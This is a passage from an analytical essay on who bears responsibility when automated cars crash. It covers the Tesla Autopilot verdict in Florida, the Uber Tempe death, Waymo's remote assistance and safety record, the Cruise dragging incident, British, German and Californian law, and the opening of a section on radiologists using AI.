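The car's records suggest that this attitude was habitual. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

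### What the plaintiffs thought was wrong with the car

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, and McGee settled with them separately. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported, but let a jury hear the claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla failed to warn of its limits. Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe.

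Tesla's manual described Autosteer as suitable only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a road with stop signs and pedestrians. The plaintiffs wanted a geofence, a digital boundary outside which the system will not switch on, and argued that General Motors already had one in Super Cruise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had also recommended such limits to carmakers in 2017. Tesla replied that SAE guidance at the time left drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a geofence was impractical. McGee's car could already detect that it was off the highway and limited his cruising speed for that reason.

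The plaintiffs also criticised the steering sensor. McGee had a hand on the wheel while he felt around for his phone, so the car did not detect that he had stopped watching the road. Mary Cummings, an expert on automated systems who testified for the plaintiffs, thought a camera would have done so sooner.

The plaintiffs' complaint that the car should have braked is weaker. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world in 2019, traveling at McGee's speed, would have stopped for a vehicle parked off the road, and that their experts could not name one that would. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car built to brake for hazards outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind might hit it. An audible warning would have been much less risky, since a false chime annoys the driver but doesn't stop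 the car.

Tesla's main argument was that McGee alone caused the crash. Bloom rejected this before the trial because Florida law allows an injury to have several causes. She held that a jury could reasonably find that Autopilot's design had made drivers, including McGee, complacent. It also helped the plaintiffs that the victims were third parties. Tesla could argue that a driver had accepted its warnings, but Benavides Leon had never seen them. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the Florida case was the first with a third-party victim. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

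### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. It valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed only its own share of that compensation:

- Total compensatory damages: $59 million + $70 million = $129 million
- Tesla's share: 33% × $129 million = $42.57 million
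- With punitive damages: $42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides Tesla's share into $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which matches the calculation. The other $86.43 million corresponds to McGee's share of the fault.

Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up more than four fifths of what Tesla has to pay. The jury ordered only Tesla to pay them, although it assigned the company the smaller share of the fault. Bloom had left punitive damages open before the trial, writing that a jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* infers from the verdict that the jury accepted the arguments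 about unsuitable roads and weak attention checks. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, far less than the jury's award.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the 11th Circuit federal appeals court, where the case was pending in July 2026.

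The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least cut them to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla owes. That would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution caps the punitive damages at its own share of the compensatory damages, which would make the total about $85 million.

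Florida case law gives some support to Tesla's challenge to the punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over another fatal 2019 Tesla crash. *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that the court found insufficient proof that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases materially identical. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case can cite McGee's long record of strikeouts, but that record concerns one driver, and a higher court might want proof that Tesla knew the system as a whole was likely to kill.

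The case also shows how much a crash inquiry can depend on the manufacturer, which holds the data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. In its August motion, Tesla had argued that the judge had earlier found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, and that the subject had unfairly inflamed the jury.

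### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber was testing its own self-driving system in a Volvo in Tempe on 18 March 2018, with a safety driver in the seat to take over if the system failed. The car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed what the system had detected and when:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
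|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing her classification and discarded her earlier movements when it did, so it could not predict her path properly |
| 1.2 | The software recognised a likely collision and began a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
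| 0.02 | The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber had added the pause because its software raised false alarms, and the company relied on the safety driver to act during it. But the alarm sounded only after the pause, a fifth of a second before the impact, when no one could have braked in time. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have prevented the death only by watching the road. She was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause.

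The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom checked the footage of its drivers. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency brake while Uber's system was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, that brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

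In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, so no civil jury divided the fault as the Florida jury later did.

Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have stopped the car and was at fault for not watching. However, she had no say in the decisions about the software, the crew size or disabling the brake, and those decisions created a job in which one person's lapse was enough to kill someone. Criminal law deals poorly with such shared fault because a prosecutor has to prove a guilty mind, which is easier to do for one person with a phone than for a company whose managers each made part of a decision.

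### How well people supervise a car

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control after a car asks them to. The average was about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had a phone or another device in their hands. At McGee's speed, a car travels nearly 250 feet in 2.7 seconds.

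Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no danger. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. A Level 2 driver would probably be slower, because the car in such experiments alerts the driver to take over. Autopilot gave McGee no such alert until less than two seconds before the crash.

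A driver who watches the road may still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. The researchers had told the drivers about the car's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. This result is awkward for both Tesla and the plaintiffs in Florida because it suggests that a better attention camera would prevent some crashes but not all.

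A fatal crash in California may illustrate this. In February 2023, a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire truck that was blocking a highway with its emergency lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that, according to vehicle data, the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, had generally kept contact with the wheel during the 12 minutes Autopilot had been active. Contact with the wheel doesn't show where he was looking. Tesla settled with his family in 2026, less than two months before the trial was due.

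Drivers also learn to satisfy the checks. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, 14 people drove Teslas for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They soon learned how quickly they had to respond to a reminder before it escalated, and did other things between reminders. The institute also rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems that year and judged 11 of them poor.

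George and colleagues studied whether drivers feel in control when they intervene. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and had them overtake a series of vehicles on a two-way road. In each automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the collision. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In the other, the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough and resumed it gradually afterwards.

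The more drivers and the automation steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. They said that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions increased it. George and colleagues treat these results as a trial of their method. The experiment was an easy test of attention because each drive lasted under two minutes and the participants knew that the automation might fail, so they had little chance to become bored or complacent. Drivers can also feel more in control than they are, as McGee may have done. But if a wheel resists correction, even an attentive driver may lose time that she needs.

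### Overriding the car and ignoring it

Tesla's defence is that McGee took control of the car by pressing the accelerator and then stopped watching the road. A crash in Katy, Texas, supports this kind of defence more clearly than the one in Florida. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 left a residential road and went through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on, and Avila's family sued him and Tesla within a week (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

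If a driver floors the accelerator, it is hard to blame Autopilot for the car's speed. The finding doesn't show why he pressed the pedal, and drivers of ordinary cars sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake. The family could argue that relying on automation makes this mistake more likely, but they would need evidence. The case is also a reason to be wary of a driver's account of what the car was doing, since a driver has an obvious reason to blame the machine.

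McGee's override was more ambiguous. He never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way down, and both sides accepted that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. Tesla had designed the car to keep steering when a driver did this, although the cruise control would no longer brake. A driver who feels the car steering itself round a bend may easily forget that it will not brake. The dashboard displayed a warning about this, but about a minute before McGee needed it.

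The plaintiffs replied more broadly that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee. Findings by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, supported this argument. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention, while its ease of use and its control over the car encouraged them to trust it. The agency also considered the name misleading. There is less evidence that drivers were actually confused. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Even a small percentage matters across a large fleet, but McGee knew that he had to supervise.

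Tesla answers that no car can be foolproof, and that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. It argues that if courts punish manufacturers for such features, fewer cars will have them and more people will die. That argument is much stronger for emergency braking, which roughly halved rear-end crashes in studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, than for automated steering. In 2024, the institute compared crash records for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Those results may not apply to Tesla, but they leave the company without a strong general reason to excuse the risks of automated steering.

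The plaintiffs have the most difficulty showing that a better design would have changed what McGee did. Cummings admitted it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The strikeouts are better evidence than general claims about complacency because they point to a specific remedy. The software Tesla issued in its December 2023 recall could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought this would probably have prevented the crash, since McGee would probably have been suspended from using it that day.

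The plaintiffs' other main expert, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the final five seconds. But Tesla had the better opportunity in the three months before that. It could have suspended McGee's access to Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts, as Moore proposed, without fitting a camera or developing a better brake.

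## Driverless taxis and the company that answers for the driving

If a driverless taxi crashes, there is no inattentive driver to share the fault, as George McGee did in Florida, or to be convicted of a crime, as Rafaela Vasquez was in Arizona. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service. Its cars work at Level 4, so nobody aboard has to supervise them. Britain, Germany and California all place responsibility for the driving mainly on the company behind the car, but they differ over what it must do and how an injured person is compensated.

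### How the car, its remote staff and the company divide the work

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking and choosing a gap in traffic | The car's software | Continuously |
| How to interpret an unclear scene, such as an odd road closure | The software, sometimes with advice from remote staff | On request, often while the car is stopped |
| Calling for help and clearing the road after a crash | Remote staff | Afterwards |
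| Which streets, speeds and weather to allow, and which software to install | The company, within the regulator's limits | Weeks or months ahead |

The passenger chooses only the destination. She may be asleep, drunk or too young to drive, and on many trips the car is empty. Even a driver at the controls needs a few seconds to take over, so a passenger in the back seat, who does not know what is about to go wrong, has no realistic chance of preventing a crash. It would be unfair to blame her for one.

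Remote staff have more influence, but they don't supervise the driving either. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends an agent a question and can use or reject the answer. About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a US-based specialist team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

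Another developer, Motional, gives an example in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point stops and proposes a route. The agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area, and the car carries out the manoeuvre only if its sensors show that the way is clear at that moment. The agent is a human in the loop while the car waits for an answer, but nobody is in or on the loop for the rest of the trip.

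In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an agent a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, the NTSB found. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers made the same mistake.

Every company that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned had assured him that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, reasonably treats the Austin case as evidence against this. A car can reject advice to drive into an object it detects, but the car in Austin requested help with the bus because it could not classify the scene itself. The report is less convincing in its objection that half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad, need no American driving licence, and have a connection delay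 of 250 milliseconds each way instead of 150. The agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, and a delay of that size is unlikely to explain the error.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Motional disclosed only that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent. Without totals, outsiders cannot judge how much a service depends on its remote staff, or whether they have time to look properly before they answer.

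In a sudden emergency, remote staff come in too late to prevent a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, although it had braked, and the child had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The human decisions that could have affected the crash came much earlier, when the company chose how fast its cars should pass a school and how cautiously they should drive near children at the roadside.

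### Britain's law, from authorisation to compensation

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* turns that division of work into legal duties. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test", which requires that its makers intend it to travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally on at least some roads. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Autopilot could not pass, however well it steered, because it depends on a watchful driver. The authorisation must also specify where and in what circumstances the car passes the test.

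Before it can authorise any vehicle, the government needs Parliament's approval for a statement of safety principles. These must be designed to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The standard for legality is looser, requiring only an acceptably low risk that a car will commit a traffic offence.

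Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, and a public register lists which company that is. The entity has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test, even after it sells the car or installs an update. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. Where nobody in the car can take over, the Act also provides for a licensed operator, who is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. A taxi company might hold both roles, or it might run cars for which the manufacturer is the entity.

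The government can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the car commits a traffic offence, and can do so temporarily on suspicion while it investigates. Giving the regulator this authority is useful because it can stop the whole fleet from repeating an offence, such as running a red light, even though it cannot prevent the first one.

Some authorised cars will have a person at the controls who is not driving, for example while the car handles a motorway by itself. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. If the car speeds or runs a red light while the self-driving feature is on, she commits no driving offence. She still has a driver's other duties, such as keeping the car insured. The weakness in her protection is that she has to prove the immunity applies, and she may need the car's records to do so.

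The car may also ask her to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. The regulations must, as far as practicable, ensure that:

- anyone who might legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- she has enough time to prepare and take control
- the car goes on driving safely and legally in the meantime
- a further alert marks the end of the period
- the car deals safely with a user who does not respond.

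McGee got 1.65 seconds and a visual alert. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds a user must get, and a safe period will depend on what people are allowed to do while the car drives. If the user ignores the demand to take over, she loses her immunity when the period ends, but the car must still handle the situation without her. A driver who has fallen ill and cannot respond may therefore survive the handover.

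Compensation follows an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim directly. A cyclist knocked down by such a car has to show that it caused her injury, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. She receives less if she was partly at fault. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer may refuse to cover a policyholder who tampered with the software or failed to install an update he knew was critical to safety.

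Much of this system is not yet operating. The 2018 Act is in force, but its insurer rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. Only the general provisions of the 2024 Act took effect when it passed. Offences covering tampering with self-driving software took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Officials have been able to grant permits for driverless taxi services since 15 May 2026, but Digital Policy Alert notes that the civil penalties for breaking a permit's terms did not take effect at the same time. Restrictions on how companies may market cars as self-driving begin on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

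The government has been aiming to have the full scheme, including authorisation, ready in the second half of 2027. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* describes a consultation, which ran until March 2026, on several of the Act's provisions. Until a car has official recognition, a person it injures may have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability.

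### Germany and California

Germany allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021, but its law requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off from outside and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. The vehicle must detect when it reaches its limits, stop safely and alert the supervisor. This resembles Waymo's remote assistance, but the German supervisor has legal duties and the power to shut the vehicle down, whereas most of Waymo's agents only advise.

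A named supervisor could easily become a moral crumple zone. German law reduces that danger by making the vehicle's keeper pay first. The keeper, which for a taxi would normally be the company that runs it, is liable for injuries even if no one was at fault, except in cases of force majeure. Its liability is limited to €10 million for all the deaths and injuries in one crash, twice the limit for ordinary cars. The keeper must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor, who is personally liable only for negligence.

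California regulates driverless taxis through permits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules, announced in April, that require a company to test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to launch a commercial service. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars, their software and the operation around them are safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, and remote staff must meet new standards for training and licences. In an emergency, local officials can close an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

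Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour dangerous. A company that fails to forward a notice may lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Under the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the company may contest the alleged violation, and a notice does not count as proof that the car is unsafe.

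Before the system began, Land Line reported critics' objection that the statute specified no consequence for receiving a notice. That criticism is still fair if the aim is to punish each offence as a court would punish a human driver's. The notices are more useful as a record of repeated mistakes, because a driverless car's illegal turn, unlike a human driver's, may come from software that thousands of cars share. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the DMV reviews each incident.

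### Waymo's safety record

Any judgement about leaving the driving to a company depends heavily on how well its cars drive. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers:

- Human drivers over the same distance: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 injury crashes
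- Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182
- Difference: 841, or 82 percent fewer

Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 percent rarer, and injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 percent rarer. Among the main crash types, rear-end crashes showed the smallest improvement, at 48 percent. All these figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

The comparison is difficult because companies must report very minor crashes, while people often report nothing. Waymo took its own crashes from mandatory federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Since people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, Waymo also raised the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and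 Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

Waymo wrote the analysis and has an interest in the result, but it bases the method on peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers at the insurers' institute read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68 percent fewer such crashes than for human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

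The institute's findings on injuries agree with Waymo's, which is good evidence, although the institute had to use mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. The institute's results varied by city. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, and in Austin it had 4 percent more, on a small sample. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods, but they show how much the result depends on what is compared.

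Empty cars further complicate the injury rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that they have fewer people to injure, which lowers the rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This reply is persuasive about the general result but does not give the exact size of the effect.

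There is not yet enough data to tell how many lives Waymo saves. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance Waymo has covered would produce only about three deaths, and chance could easily double or halve that number. The figures also do not show that Waymo would meet the British standard, because they compare its cars with all human drivers, including dangerous ones. Waymo has used simulations to compare its software with an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but there is no real-world crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover.

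### The freeway ban and the school-bus recall

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones after earlier corrections.

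Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California's freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

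The ban is consistent with the favourable crash figures, which cover only surface streets and count only crashes. A car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate, even if the workers had to jump out of the way. Regulators need both kinds of evidence, because crash rates show how a fleet performs on average and near misses can reveal a particular fault before it kills someone. California was able to ban the cars only from the roads where they had shown the fault, and they went on carrying passengers in the cities.

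Corrections also fell short with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year. More illegal passes followed in January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem and noted that the NTSB had opened its own investigation, in addition to an earlier one by the federal road safety agency.

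A recall of this sort can reach every car in a fleet quickly, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of human drivers. But the company both writes the correction and does most of the testing. After repeated failures, a regulator has reason to demand evidence that the new software works before the cars return to the conditions in which they failed, as California has now done for freeways.

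### Cruise and the information it left out

A regulator can use these powers well only if the company tells it what happened. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

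Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and told them about the collision but not the dragging. The company later maintained that it had played the full video, while the DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. According to the firm, staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interfered with playback. The firm blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

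Whatever the motive for leaving out the dragging, the omission mattered because this was the part of the crash that Cruise's engineers could most clearly have prevented. The human driver had caused the first impact, so an official who knew only about that impact could reasonably have concluded that the taxi had done as well as it could. Without knowing about the dragging, the regulator had no reason to ask whether every other Cruise car would do the same.

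The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned and it dismissed nine other leaders. It paid $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing permission to operate did Cruise far more harm, and General Motors gave up the taxi service in December 2024. The California Assembly Transportation Committee still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing.

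Under Britain's Act, a similar failure could be a crime. Giving false safety information or withholding it is an offence, with an aggravated version where someone dies or is seriously injured. The company must nominate an individual to answer for the information, and that person and senior managers can be liable as well as the company. Using criminal law here is sensible because it is much easier to prove that a manager hid a known fact than that she was responsible for one weak line of reasoning in the software.

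California's newer rules still rely a good deal on the company's honesty. An officer leaves a notice in the car or sends it to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer forwards it to the DMV. The threat of losing a permit is a strong incentive to comply, but having the police also send a copy directly to the DMV would be an easy safeguard. The state's April rules fill one gap the insurers' institute identified by requiring companies to report how far their cars travel.

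### Blame and the cost of a claim

A critic might say that these measures make companies pay without making anyone accept blame. A dangerous human driver can go to prison, but a corporation can treat a fine as an ordinary expense, as the penalties against Cruise suggest. The objection is weaker when a company could lose its permit, because it cannot budget for losing its whole business. British prosecutors would also be able to pursue individuals who conceal safety information, but these offences would not cover a manager who approved a badly designed car and reported everything truthfully. To punish that manager, prosecutors would need a more general offence, such as gross negligence manslaughter. They would then have to divide responsibility for a collective decision, a difficulty that helped Uber avoid charges in Arizona.

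Sometimes nobody will deserve punishment, because everyone took proper care and the software still made a fatal mistake. The remote agent who answered one question wrongly might then be the easiest person to convict. The victim's family should still get a full explanation and evidence that the company has changed the software. They can get both without anyone being punished, provided the company has to disclose what it knows.

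Victims may find it harder to get compensation. After an ordinary crash, an injured person claims that the other driver was careless, and insurers settle most such claims without much argument. If the driver is software, an American victim may have to prove that a complex product was defective. The victims in the Florida Autopilot case needed six years, several experts and data recovered by an outside researcher to win a verdict. A person with a broken wrist and $15,000 in bills could not sensibly bring a case like that, even if she were certain to win.

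A large company may settle to avoid bad publicity, and Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its taxi dragged. But someone with a minor injury has less bargaining power, and a private settlement may keep the public from learning what happened. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler claim, in which a court would hold the manufacturer responsible if the software drove less carefully than a competent human driver. A car that ran a red light would be negligent for the same reason a person would be, and nobody would have to examine its code. A new European Union directive will also make product claims easier to prove.

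The British and German arrangements help more, because the victim does not have to argue about fault or defects. In Britain, the insurer pays the cyclist and then decides whether to pursue the manufacturer. The insurer can afford engineers and may have fifty similar claims to use as evidence of a pattern. In Germany, the cyclist claims against the vehicle's keeper, whose insurer pays up to the limit.

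An injured person may still need to prove that the car was driving itself when it hit her, or that it hit her at all. The company usually holds the evidence. Germany's law therefore requires the keeper to store data about such events and lets an injured person demand the data she needs for her claim.

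## Radiologists who read scans with AI

A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, usually makes the final decision on every scan, even when software has examined it first. As the human in the loop, she is much better placed to catch a mistake than a driver supervising Autopilot, because she has time to look, sees the same image as the software, and stays in practice by reading scans all day. Human oversight should therefore work at least as well in radiology as in other settings.

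Trials provide good evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers. There is much less evidence that giving radiologists the final say leads to better decisions than the AI would make alone. In one trial of difficult diagnoses, doctors who could consult an AI model scored well below the model alone.

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, in which women without symptoms have regular X-rays called mammograms. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram and either clear the woman or recall her for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

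### Ways to combine a reader and software

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the radiologists do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Marks suspicious spots or suggests a rating | Decide with the marks or rating in view |
| Triage | Scores each scan for risk | One or two of them read the scan, depending on its score |
| Second reader | Replaces one of the two radiologists | One reads independently, and a meeting settles the scans that either reader flagged |
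| Third reader | Reads in addition to both radiologists | Both read as usual, and the meeting also considers scans that only the software flagged |
| AI first, with human review | Gives a finding on every scan | Confirm or change the finding |

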